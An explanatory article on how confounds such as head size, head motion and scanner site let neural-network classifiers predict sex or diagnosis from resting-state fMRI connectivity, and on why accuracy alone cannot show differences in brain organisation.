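# Confounds and shortcut learning in neural networks that classify people from brain scans

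## What a brain-scan classifier measures, and what a confound is

Brain-scan classifiers are statistical models, often neural networks, that sort people into groups from images of their brains. Researchers have trained them to tell men from women, and people with a diagnosis such as autism or depression from people without one. Much of this work uses resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging (resting-state fMRI), which takes a series of brain images sensitive to blood oxygen while a person lies in the scanner with no task to do.

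The classifiers often do well, but their accuracy doesn't show that the brains of the two groups work differently. Men have larger heads than women on average. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers do, and a hospital that scans mostly patients may own a different machine from the university that scans mostly volunteers. Head size, movement and scanner type all leave traces in the images, and a model can use these to identify the right group without any information about how the brain functions. Statisticians call such a variable a confound. In machine learning, a rule that exploits one is called a shortcut.

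Sex is the best label for studying confounds, because datasets routinely record it and its most obvious confound, brain size, is easy to measure. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) also gives medical reasons to study how male and female brains differ, citing women's higher vulnerability to depression and the higher prevalence of autism in men. "Sex" in these studies means the category recorded in the dataset, usually male or female, not gender identity or hormone levels. *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond* (Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) notes that strength training can shift a person's sex-hormone levels without changing their sex.

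### From blood oxygen to a table of correlations

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, by picking up changes in deoxygenated haemoglobin. This is the blood pigment after it has given up its oxygen, and its magnetic properties differ from those of the oxygenated kind. When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need. The surplus of oxygenated blood raises the signal. This response is slow and small, peaking 5 to 6 seconds after the activity and usually changing the signal by 0.5% to 1.5%, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) reports that the signal matches local field potentials,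 which mostly reflect the input a region receives, more closely than it matches the rate at which the region's neurons fire.

The fMRI signal does not track even energy use as closely as the textbook account suggests. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow and oxygen consumption alongside the fMRI signal in 40 volunteers. Where mental arithmetic raised the signal, blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen consumption by 3.1%, roughly as the textbook account predicts. But in about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes that make up the image) whose signal changed significantly during the tasks, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A standard model of the blood response allows for this, predicting that the signal will fall by 1.3% if oxygen consumption rises by 23% and flow by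 only about 5%. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for glucose, whose consumption rose during a task in some regions where the fMRI signal stayed flat or dropped.

Both studies compared tasks with a baseline, so they didn't measure how badly resting-state correlations misrepresent neural activity. They do show that the signal is primarily vascular, and anything that alters blood flow can alter it. Breathing, for example, changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes blood flow to the brain, as Lynch, Silver and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prevalent and sex-biased breathing patterns modify functional connectivity MRI in young adults*.

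A classifier rarely works on the raw images. In a fairly typical example, More and colleagues used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans of young American adults. The scanner took an image of each person's brain every 0.72 seconds, for a total of 1,200 images over a little more than 14 minutes. Software then estimated and removed some of the effects of head movement, and warped every brain to fit a standard template, so that a given coordinate marks roughly the same place in everyone. The researchers placed 160 spheres on the template, each 10 mm across, and averaged the signal of all the voxels inside each one, which reduced many thousands of voxels to 160 time series.

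The next step is to compare the regions in pairs. Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the fMRI signals of two regions. For regions *i* and *j*, with signals *x*ᵢ(*t*) and *x*ⱼ(*t*) and averages *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ, it is

*r*ᵢⱼ = Σₜ (*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *m*ⱼ) / √[ Σₜ (*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ)² · Σₜ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *m*ⱼ)² ]

The correlation is 1 when the two signals rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises in exact proportion as the other falls. The correlations for all pairs of regions form a 160 × 160 connectivity matrix. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal carries no information because every region correlates perfectly with itself, which leaves 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 distinct connections per person. More and colleagues applied a standard transformation that stretches out values near 1 and −1, then gave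 their connectivity model only the resulting 12,720 numbers for each person.

"Connectivity" is a slightly misleading word for this, because two regions can be highly correlated without being linked by a nerve fibre or exchanging signals. A slow change in breathing that dims the signal across the whole brain will also make regions correlate.

### Training and scoring a classifier

Training starts with a table of features, **X**, which has one row per person and one column per connection, and a list of those people's known labels, **y**. The training procedure adjusts a function to minimize the error between the score it computes from each row of **X** and that person's label in **y**. A cut-off then turns the score into a category. In a linear model, the function is a weighted sum of the connections. A neural network uses several layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps in between, so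 it can also use combinations of connections. Both kinds of model can take similar input. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026), for example, applies a neural network to 116 × 116 connectivity matrices. Any pattern in **X** that helps separate the labels will lower the error, whether or not it comes from brain function.

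Accuracy is the share of people whom the model labels correctly. It misleads when the groups are unequal. In a sample of 90 controls and 10 patients, a model that labels everyone a control is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labelled correctly in each group, which is 50% for this model. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the cut-off score used to assign labels. It is the probability that the model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. More and colleagues' connectivity model reached an AUC of 0.874 for sex before they corrected for anything. If higher scores mean "male", the model scored a randomly picked man above a randomly picked woman about 87 times in 100.

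None of these figures is useful if it is calculated on the same people the model trained on. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of a dataset and testing on the part left out. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, describe the common version, in which the researcher splits the sample into *k* equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until every person has been tested once. With *k* = 10 and the 377 people in More and colleagues' main sample, each round trains on about 340 people and tests on about 37.

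Cross-validation draws its test cases from the same scanner, recruitment drive and processing software as its training cases. External validation is a harder test because it uses people from a dataset that played no part in training. More and colleagues tested their models on 54 further people from the Human Connectome Project to see whether the result held for new people under the same conditions. They also tested them on 484 people from a separate collection made near New York, with a different scanner model and an age range of 6 to 85 instead of 22 to 37.

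### What makes a variable a confound

A confound is a variable, other than the construct of interest, that is related to both the scan data and the label. The construct is what a study is intended to measure, which in this field is usually a group difference in functional brain organisation. In the standard description, a third variable Z influences both the features X and the label Y. This makes X and Y correlated, so a model can predict Y from X even if there is no other connection between them.

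Site is an example of a confound. Suppose one hospital contributes 90 patients and 10 controls to a study, and another contributes 10 patients and 90 controls. The hospital (Z) affects X because it determines which scanner took the images, and it affects Y because it determines how likely a participant is to be a patient. A model that recognised the scanner and labelled everyone from the first hospital "patient" and everyone from the second "control" would be right 90% of the time.

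Komeyer and colleagues give an example in which sex is Z. They predicted people's grip strength from their grey matter volume, using data from the UK Biobank, a very large health study. The model explained 40% of the variation in grip strength, but only 3% after they subtracted the part of the data that a linear model predicts from sex. Total grey matter correlated with grip strength at 0.44 in the pooled sample, but at only 0.22 among men and 0.15 among women. Men have more grey matter and stronger grips on average, and the first model's predictions relied largely on that difference.

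In sex classification, sex affects how large the brain grows, and brain size affects the scan measurements. More and colleagues instead draw brain size as a Z that influences both the scan and the person's sex. Komeyer and colleagues would call brain size a mediator here, a step on the path from a cause to its effect, because they reserve "confounder" for a common cause. They also describe a collider, which is a common effect. For example, if two unrelated conditions can each put a person in hospital, a study of hospital patients will find them linked. Confounders, mediators and colliders can all produce the same correlations, so Komeyer and colleagues call the purely correlational definition of a confound faulty.

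They are right about causal claims, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and adjusting for a collider can create a false association. Still, most of the imaging literature uses the looser sense. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) explicitly adopts it as a practitioner's definition that does not imply causality. This definition is adequate for listing the ways a prediction can be right for an uninteresting reason, but researchers still have to decide what to remove from the data.

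Whether a variable counts as a confound depends on the research question and, as Chyzhyk and colleagues point out, can never be determined from the data alone. Someone who asks whether male and female connectivity matrices differ at all should not adjust for brain size, since it is part of the answer. But brain size is a confound for More and colleagues, who ask whether male and female brains differ functionally once the difference in size is removed. The same applies to head motion in patients. If patients move more wherever doctors will use a diagnostic tool, forcing the tool to ignore motion may make it worse, although a tool that detects *only* motion is a waste of scanner time. For a scientist who wants to describe the illness in the brain, motion is a confound.

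### Four sources of a correct prediction

When a classifier gets someone's label right, the information may have come from any of four places.

The difference may have come from the construct, meaning that activity in two regions really is more closely coordinated in one group than in the other, and the matrix reflects this. Describing a difference as "functional" implies this explanation.

The classifier's accuracy may have come from some other real difference between the bodies of the two groups, such as brain size in the case of sex. More and colleagues found a significant sex difference in brain size in all three of their samples. Warping every brain to the same template does not remove the effect of size. The connections their model weighted most heavily before correction for brain size tended to correlate more strongly with size than those it weighted most heavily afterwards. One plausible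 explanation is that a larger brain has to shrink more to fit the template, so a 10 mm sphere on the template covers more of its actual tissue. The size difference between men and women is real, but it is still a confound for any claim about functional organisation, because head circumference alone would predict sex better than chance without measuring brain function.

A third possibility is a measurement artefact, something that the act of scanning puts into the data. Head motion is the standard case. Children and older people move more in the scanner than young adults, and Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that scan-based markers of brain ageing may therefore be "nothing more than expensive measurements of head motion". Scanners also differ in hardware and settings, and the images differ with them. (Breathing is awkward to classify. If men and women breathe differently at rest, that is a real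 bodily difference, but it reaches the connectivity matrix as contamination of a signal meant to track neurons.)

The last source is a sampling artefact, which comes from who was recruited where rather than from the measurement itself. The two hospitals above are an example. A difference between scanners does not affect what a classifier's output means as long as both are used on the same mix of people. The difference predicts the diagnosis only when recruitment leaves one scanner with a higher proportion of people who have it. If the hospitals swapped patients, the difference would stop predicting the diagnosis or would predict the reverse.

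### Overfitting, leakage and shortcuts

Besides confounds, two other failures can make a high score untrustworthy. They are easy to mistake for shortcut learning, but they need different remedies.

A model overfits when it fits noise peculiar to its training sample. *Description, prediction and causation* reports a demonstration with 100 cases and 51 variables, all of them random numbers. A model that used 50 of the variables to predict the remaining one appeared to explain 60% of its variation, when the true figure was zero. The risk of overfitting is far greater with connectivity data. With 12,720 connections and 377 people, even a linear model can reproduce almost any assignment of labels, including a random one. Properly done cross-validation detects this, because a model fitted to random labels would fail on people outside the training sample.

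Leakage occurs when information that should have been kept out reaches a model or its evaluation. Suppose someone searches all 377 people for the 100 connections that best separate men from women, then runs cross-validation using those connections. Every test case has already helped to choose the features, so the score will be too high. The review *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (2021) found at least three studies that had selected features using the whole sample. Relatives can cause a subtler form of leakage because siblings' brains resemble each other. More and colleagues kept siblings out of their samples altogether.

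Data leakage is common. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) studied it in connectivity data in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. Their preprint, *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, cites a survey that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields. In psychiatry more broadly, *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (2022) judged that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models had either kept feature selection and tuning inside the cross-validation or fixed the predictors beforehand, so that no selection was needed.

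A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data but relies on something other than the construct. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped under it several failures that researchers had described separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, the researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use location instead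 of shape.

The training data allowed more than one solution. Classifying by shape would have worked, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network had not overfitted, since the rule it had learned held for pictures it had never seen, and there was no leakage, since the test pictures were separate from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a test on similar data cannot distinguish between such rules. Telling them apart requires a test set that differs systematically from the training set, so that one rule still works and another fails.

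If a sex classifier relies on a quirk of one hospital's scanner, it will probably fail on scans from elsewhere. If it relies on brain size, it will probably keep working, because men have larger brains on average in other datasets too. To detect its reliance on brain size, a researcher has to test it on men and women whose brains are the same size.

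## Why accuracy alone cannot show where the information came from

Researchers who train brain-scan classifiers often go from an accuracy figure to a conclusion about brains. Written out in full, the argument has five statements:

1. A model labels new people correctly more often than chance.
2. So the scans carry information about the label.
3. So the information lies in how the brain functions.
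4. So the two groups' brains differ in functional organisation.
5. So the groups have two distinct kinds of brain.

Accuracy supports only the move from 1 to 2. Each later move needs its own evidence, which papers often leave out. In *Because the machine can discriminate* (2023), the sociologist Jeffrey Lockhart reviewed 53 papers that predict sex from brain images, 26 of which aimed to show that human brains come in distinct male and female forms. In one paper, Brennan, Wu and Fan wrote that above-chance classification "would demonstrate that dimorphism exists in the brain". Dimorphism means the existence of two distinct forms, so they went directly from 1 to 5.

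### From accuracy to information

If the scans of men and women were alike in every respect, a model could beat chance on new people only through luck or leakage. A significance test assesses whether luck is a plausible explanation. A model that guesses at random the sex of 100 people, half of them men, will score 50% on average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a score of 60% is probably not luck. With 10,000 people the standard deviation is half a point, so a score of 51% is just as unlikely to be luck. A statistically significant result can therefore reflect very little information.

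Lockhart found that neuroscientists sometimes cite statistical significance when accuracy is lower than they hoped. Chekroud and colleagues (2016) reported 95% accuracy in classifying sex from brain scans, which dropped to 70% once they adjusted for confounds. They then argued that their models "remained significant". This was true, but it supports only the claim that the adjusted scans still carry some information about sex.

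A score at chance doesn't show that two groups' scans are the same, because a different model might have found a difference. But a good score puts an exact limit on how similar the scans can be. The overlap between two distributions is the area they share, from 0% if they are completely apart to 100% if they are identical. Where both groups occur, a model can do no better than pick the more common one, and it will be wrong about the rest. With groups of equal size, accuracy can therefore be at most 1 − overlap/2. The best accuracies in Lockhart's 53 papers range from 51% to 98% and average 82%. If a model's true accuracy is 82%, the overlap is at most 36%. This limit applies to the scans, which may include traces of head size, breathing and the scanner, so it doesn't show how much the brains themselves overlap.

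### From information to brain function

The two hospitals described earlier had a 90:10 split of patients and controls, but a milder imbalance can inflate accuracy nearly as much. Suppose site A scans 80 men and 20 women, and site B scans 20 men and 80 women. Suppose also that male and female brains do not differ at all, but the two scanners leave different marks on the images. A model that identifies the scanner and labels everyone from site A male and everyone from site B female will classify 80 of the 100 people at each site correctly, for an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80.

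It doesn't have to recognise the site perfectly. If it gets the site right 85% of the time, its accuracy is

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

The second term is there because a model that mistakes the site will still get the person's sex right 20% of the time. Cross-validation won't reveal that the model relies on site, because its test cases have the same imbalance. Even if the sex ratio were only 60:40 at one site and 40:60 at the other, a model that recognised the site perfectly would classify sex with 60% accuracy, which is statistically significant in a sample of 200.

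A researcher who suspects that the model is relying on the site can check in two ways. The first is to calculate the AUC within each site. It will be 0.5, because the scores of people from the same site don't depend on their sex. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because it is still 80% at site A, where the model calls everyone male and most people are. The second is to test the model on new people from both sites, with equal numbers of men and women at each. Accuracy then drops to 50%, whether the model recognises the site perfectly or only 85% of the time.

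These checks work because studies record where each scan took place. They do not help with a confound that nobody measured. A confound that accompanies the label everywhere, as head size does with sex, can also be strong even when there is nothing unusual about how people were recruited. Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, split 1,118 young adults at the median intracranial volume. The larger half contained 83% of the men and the smaller half 83% of the women. Guessing these people's sex from head size alone would be right 83% of the time, slightly above the average of the best accuracies that Lockhart collected.

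### From brain function to functional organisation

Even after a researcher has ruled out every explanation that doesn't involve neurons, the difference between the groups might reflect a temporary state. If one group were more anxious in the scanner, or more likely to doze off, its brain activity would differ even if both groups' brains were organised in the same way.

Claims about organisation also tend to name the regions or connections that differ, and classifiers don't identify these reliably. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes how researchers go wrong when they use a model built for prediction as an explanation. For instance, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish men from women by the shape of the cortex, and it reached 97% accuracy. They concluded from its weights that the main difference lay in the frontal and limbic lobes. But their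 method assumed that only a few features matter, so it would have picked out a few regions even if the real difference were spread across the whole cortex.

Models can also be equally accurate while relying on different features. If two neighbouring regions carry the same information, one model may use the first and another the second, and a small change in the data can change which region a model uses. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the same grey matter data, without correcting for brain size. All five were 86–90% accurate but appeared to rely on different regions, which the researchers took as evidence against universal male and female brain types. Del Giudice replies that such disagreement is normal among predictive models and is no evidence either way. That seems right, so a classifier's weights can neither establish a difference in brain organisation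 nor rule one out.

### How small differences add up

Even if men and women do differ in functional organisation, high accuracy wouldn't show that they have two kinds of brain, because many small differences can add up to an accurate prediction.

The usual measure of a difference on one feature is Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off lies halfway between the means, *d*/2 standard deviations from each. For groups of equal size, as Del Giudice (2022) sets out in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, this gives

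best accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. A feature with *d* = 0.3 gives Φ(0.15), or 56%. The two groups overlap by 88% on it.

If *k* such features are independent within each sex and we add them up, the gap between the group means becomes *k* times as large. The standard deviation becomes only √*k* times as large, because independent variations partly cancel. The combined difference, *D*, is therefore *d*√*k*. With 100 features, *D* is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the best accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%.

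| Independent features, each with *d* = 0.3 | Combined *D* | Best accuracy | Overlap on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 56% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% | 64% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 77% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 93% | 13% |
| 400 | 6.00 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

As accuracy climbs from 56% to 99.9%, men and women still overlap by 88% on every single feature.

The accuracy depends heavily on whether the features are independent. In general *D* = √(**d**ᵀ**R**⁻¹**d**), where **d** is the list of differences and **R** is the matrix of correlations between the features within each sex. If every pair of the 100 features correlates at only 0.1, *D* falls from 3 to 0.91 and the best accuracy from 93% to 68%. Adding more such features would leave the accuracy at 68%. Other patterns of correlation can make *D* larger instead, so *D* can't be calculated from the differences alone.

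A *d* of 0.3 is realistic. *Sex differences in gray matter volume* reports consistent differences in 19 of 116 brain regions after adjustment for brain size, with average values of *d* between 0.22 and 0.38. Nineteen independent features with *d* = 0.3 would give 74% accuracy. Researchers disagree about how many such differences exist. A review by Eliot and colleagues found almost none once studies accounted for brain size, whereas Williams and colleagues, who analysed about 40,000 scans, found many in both directions. *Sex differences in the human brain* argues that Eliot and colleagues may have underestimated how consistent the differences are because of the methods used in the studies they reviewed.

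The formula also applies to confounds. Four unrelated confounds with *d* = 0.5 each together give *D* = 1 and 69% accuracy. A single confound can also leave faint traces in a hundred connections. Averaging them cancels the noise and leaves the confound, so a classifier can rely on head size even if each of its connections is only weakly related to it. Unlike separate signals, traces of a single confound can't predict the label better than the confound itself does. For head size in the sample of young adults, that limit is roughly 83% accuracy.

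A high total can also depend on very few features. In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, a 2012 study of answers to a personality questionnaire, Del Giudice and colleagues found *D* = 2.71 between men and women. Without sensitivity, the trait that differed most, *D* was 1.71. By the formula, removing this one trait lowers accuracy from 91% to 80%. Someone who saw only the 91% could not tell that it depended so heavily on one variable. In a brain scan, that variable could be head size.

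### What a more flexible model can find

A linear model can only add up weighted features, so it misses some real differences completely. For example, two connections could each have the same mean and spread in both sexes, but have a correlation with each other of 0.8 among men and −0.8 among women. Both connections then have *d* = 0, and the best linear model is at chance. But a model that multiplies the two values, each measured from its mean, can classify a person as male when the product is positive and female when it is negative. If the values are normally distributed, it will be right with probability ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80%.

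A neural network can learn a rule like this without being told to look for one. Del Giudice points out that in such cases accuracy depends on which model the researcher chose, and Φ(*D*/2) no longer gives the best possible score. There are hints of this in real data. Sepehrband and colleagues compared a classifier with a standard statistical analysis of the same cortical measurements, and several regions were important to the classifier even though the standard analysis found no significant sex difference in them. Del Giudice suggests that the classifier may have picked up interactions that the simpler analysis could not represent.

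Confounds can also involve combinations of connections. For example, two scanners could differ in how a pair of connections vary together. If one of them scanned mostly men, a network could use the pattern to identify the scanner and so predict a person's sex. A researcher who compared the scanners one connection at a time would find no difference. The more kinds of pattern a model can represent, the more ways it can use a confound, and the harder it is to be sure that a correction has removed them all.

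Large networks are also hard to inspect. They often have more adjustable parameters than training cases, and the techniques for explaining them mostly describe how a network reaches its predictions, not how men's and women's brains differ. In *Not so binary or generalizable*, a letter about a study by Ryali and colleagues, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) object that perfectly separating men from women is trivial for a network with millions of parameters and only 1,500 observations. They add that a phenomenon either needs a deep network to model it or has a form that scientists can learn from, but not both. This last claim goes too far, because a network might be the only model in a study to detect a rule as simple as the product of two connections, which scientists could write in one line once they had identified it.

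The way researchers choose models adds to the problem. Lockhart counts 16 of 53 papers that use sex prediction only to demonstrate a new method. In these papers, researchers assume that male and female brains differ and treat higher accuracy as a sign of a better algorithm. This standard rewards anything that raises accuracy, including a better way of measuring head size from the scan.

### Two kinds, a continuum or a mosaic

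Researchers hold three main views on how sex relates to the brain, and all three can accommodate an accurate classifier.

On the categorical view, men and women have two distinct kinds of brain. J. D. Rosenblatt defended this view in a 2016 letter, concluding from a classification accuracy of about 80% that brains are "typically male or typically female". Chekroud and colleagues compared men and women to dogs and cats, which are easy to tell apart as whole animals even though no single physical feature reliably distinguishes them. They conceded that there is no strict dichotomy, and according to *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* they regard the mosaic and dimorphic views as compatible.

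The continuum view places every brain on a line from female to male. *The Human Brain Is Best Described as Being on a Female/Male Continuum* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier's output as a score between 0 and 1 instead of turning it into a label.

On the mosaic view, brains neither come in two kinds nor fall along a single line from male to female. Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015) argue in *Sex beyond the genitalia* that it makes sense to speak of male and female brains only if the sexes overlap little on each feature and each brain is internally consistent, with all its features in the male form or all in the female form. Without that consistency, people can't be placed on a single line either, because a brain may be at the male end for one region and the female end for another.

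To test for consistency in their first sample, of 169 women and 112 men, they took the ten grey matter regions with the largest sex differences (*d* between 0.70 and 0.84). For each region, they defined a male end containing the most extreme third of the men and a female end containing the most extreme third of the women. Of the whole sample, 35% had at least one region at the male end and at least one at the female end. Only 6% had all ten regions in the same zone, mostly the intermediate zone between the two ends.

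Critics responded within days by training classifiers on the same data and predicting sex with 69–77% accuracy. This accuracy is compatible with the mosaic finding. In the worked example with 100 features, the average man falls on the male side of the midpoint for 56 features and on the female side for 44, and the reverse holds for the average woman. A classifier can reach 93% accuracy in this example even though everybody is a mosaic. Joel's reply, *Response to Del Guidice et al online publication 2015* (2015), restates that the question was how far the categories "male" and "female" extend into the brain, which is different from whether a person's sex can be predicted from their brain.

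But a lack of consistency can't rule out two kinds of brain, because people can fall into two groups without being consistent. In their 2015 paper, Joel and colleagues applied the consistency test to students' answers about ten highly stereotyped activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows. The students formed two groups that matched their sex quite closely, yet 55% of them had activities at both ends and only 1.2% were consistent.

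Accuracy can't show whether male and female brains are two distinct kinds either. Even perfectly distinct kinds will produce errors if the measurements are noisy enough, as blurred photographs of cats and dogs would. An 18% error rate therefore doesn't rule out two kinds, although Lockhart argues that a model with 82% accuracy fails to separate male from female because it puts 18% of people in the wrong category. Accuracy near 100% wouldn't prove that there are two kinds, because 400 small differences are enough to produce it. The form of the output can't answer the question either, because it comes from the design of the model. A classifier with two labels will sort any set of people into two groups, and its underlying score will form a continuum even for cats and dogs. Accuracy can refute the claim that men's and women's scans are indistinguishable, but none of the three views requires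 that claim.

Methods that don't start from the two labels are better suited to the question. Taxometric methods, for instance, test whether a set of measurements reflects separate classes or differences of degree. *Recommendations for sex/gender neuroimaging research* describes how Carothers and Reis applied these methods to psychological attributes and found that the sexes mostly differ by degree.

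Joel and colleagues (2018) built a model of brain structure from one sex only, then classed new brains as normal or anomalous by their average distance from the most similar brains in the model. As a control, they tried the method on the faces of two monkey species, and it classed every face from the species left out of the model as anomalous. The method separated human brains by sex far less well. In their first dataset, a model built from women's brains classed women as normal only 1.09 times as often as men. The corresponding ratio in their second dataset was 1.16, yet an ordinary classifier was about 77% accurate at identifying sex in that dataset.

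Both results can hold because a classifier can use the one direction in which the sexes differ, while a method based on overall distance also counts all the other ways in which people's brains vary. An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a *D* of about 1.5. If the 116 regions in this analysis were independent, standardised measurements, a difference of that size would put a man and a woman only about 0.5% further apart, on average, than two men. The distance result is therefore good evidence that sex accounts for little of the total variation in brain structure, but not that the classifier's 77% is spurious.

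The same team also ran clustering algorithms, which group people by similarity without information about their sex. With raw volumes, the two clusters partly matched sex. In the division that best separated the sexes, two women had a 71% chance of landing in the same cluster and two men 61%, against 35% for a man and a woman. But the clusters matched brain size more closely. Two people with small brains shared a cluster 89% of the time, while a person with a small brain and a person with a large one shared a cluster 19% of the time. After the researchers corrected the volumes for brain size, a man and a woman were about as likely to share a cluster as two people of the same sex.

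## Studies that predict sex from resting-state scans

Published accuracies for predicting sex from resting-state scans range from 67.5% to 94.7%, and most lie between 80% and 90%. Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?*, a review of 35 studies that classify sex from several kinds of brain scan. The three highest resting-state accuracies come from models that use how signals change over time instead of a single correlation for each pair of regions. All three studies used scans of the same young adults from the Human Connectome Project.

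Reported accuracies vary because the studies used different tests as well as different models. Most of the scores come from cross-validation within one dataset, and accuracy has usually dropped when researchers tested a trained classifier on a different dataset.

### One region at a time

Weis, Patil and colleagues (2019) measured this drop in *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity*. They trained classifiers on 434 people from the Human Connectome Project, half of them men. They tested the classifiers on 310 others from the same project, then on 941 people from 1000BRAINS, a population study that used a different scanner. The average age was 63 in the 1000BRAINS sample and 29 in the training sample. The 1000BRAINS participants also kept their eyes closed during the scan, whereas the Human Connectome Project asked people to look at a white cross.

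The researchers divided the brain into 436 regions, which gives 94,830 connections per person. To avoid fitting a model with so many features to only 434 people, they trained a separate classifier for each region, using just that region's 435 correlations with the rest of the brain. Each classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest-margin boundary. They used a version that allows curved boundaries.

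With 436 classifiers, some will score well by chance, so Weis and colleagues shuffled the sex labels 5,000 times and recorded the best accuracy that any region reached each time. Chance could plausibly explain accuracies up to about 63%, and all but five regions exceeded that threshold in cross-validation. For comparison, the researchers also trained one classifier on all the connections at once.

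| Tested on | Best region | Average region | All connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample (cross-validation) | 75.1% | 68.7% | 74.8% |
| 310 others from the same project | 72.6% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| 941 people from 1000BRAINS | 65.7% | 60.0% | 51.1% |

Men made up 54.4% of the 1000BRAINS sample, so guessing "male" every time would have been more accurate than the whole-brain classifier. Weis and colleagues suggest that this classifier had overfitted because it used so many features. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had merely memorised noise in its training sample would also have failed on the 310 new people from the same project. The classifier's accuracy dropped by only four points on that group, but fell sharply when the scanner, the instructions and the participants' ages all changed.

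Men may still have scored higher than women while the new conditions shifted everyone's score, putting the old cut-off in the wrong place. An AUC would show whether this happened, but the study reports accuracies.

The single-region classifiers held up better. The same patch of the right middle cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, gave the highest accuracy in all three tests. The ranking of all 436 regions in cross-validation correlated at 0.99 with their ranking in each of the other samples. This is surprisingly high, because chance should have changed the order much more. With 310 people, the standard error of one region's accuracy is about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation between regions (3.0 points).

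Weis and colleagues subtracted women's average connectivity from men's in each sample. The resulting pattern correlated at 0.60 between the two Human Connectome Project samples, but at only 0.26 between the training sample and 1000BRAINS, whose participants were older and were scanned on a different scanner. Some of the sex difference recurred in 1000BRAINS, but most of the pattern didn't.

The study addresses some confounds. Men and women moved nearly the same amount on average in every sample, and the best region still reached 71.8% accuracy in a subsample where the sexes had equal grey matter volume. The researchers made no comparable check for breathing.

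Weis and colleagues then used BrainMap, a database of earlier brain-imaging experiments, to see which mental tasks tend to activate the regions that best predicted sex. The results included emotion, social cognition, memory and language, which they took as a sign that men and women organise these abilities differently. But the top region was linked to pain and to holding back an action, and most regions take part in many tasks. Such a search can suggest what to test next, but it can't establish a difference in how people think. The study's overall conclusion is modest: its data show a clear link between sex and connectivity but "do not support a clear-cut dimorphism".

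Training on varied data can also help a classifier work on new datasets. *Sex classification from functional brain connectivity* compared classifiers trained on single datasets with classifiers trained on several pooled datasets, and the pooled ones mostly did better on new data. The pooled training sets were also larger, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from size. The researchers adjusted for age but not for brain size, and training on varied data would not remove that confound.

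### Larger samples and younger people

Zhang and colleagues, who scored brains on a continuum from female to male, reached 80.5% accuracy within the UK Biobank and 77.8% on a second cohort, a small drop compared with the one in 1000BRAINS. When they accounted for head motion, signal quality and brain size, the average sex differences in connectivity changed little in most analyses, but the results for individual connections in the UK Biobank were less stable.

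Leming and Suckling (2021), in *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, trained convolutional neural networks on connectivity matrices from about 17,000 UK Biobank scans. They used an algorithm to balance several confounds between the men and women. The AUC was 0.89 for resting-state scans, 0.77 for task scans and 0.85 for the two combined. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both sexes, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%.

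Citations can distort figures like these. *Deep learning inductive biases for fMRI time series classification during resting-state* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study as "achieving nearly 95% accuracy", which is incompatible with the AUC. If a cut-off classified 95% of men and 95% of women correctly, a random man would score above it and a random woman below it 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the AUC would have to be at least 0.90.

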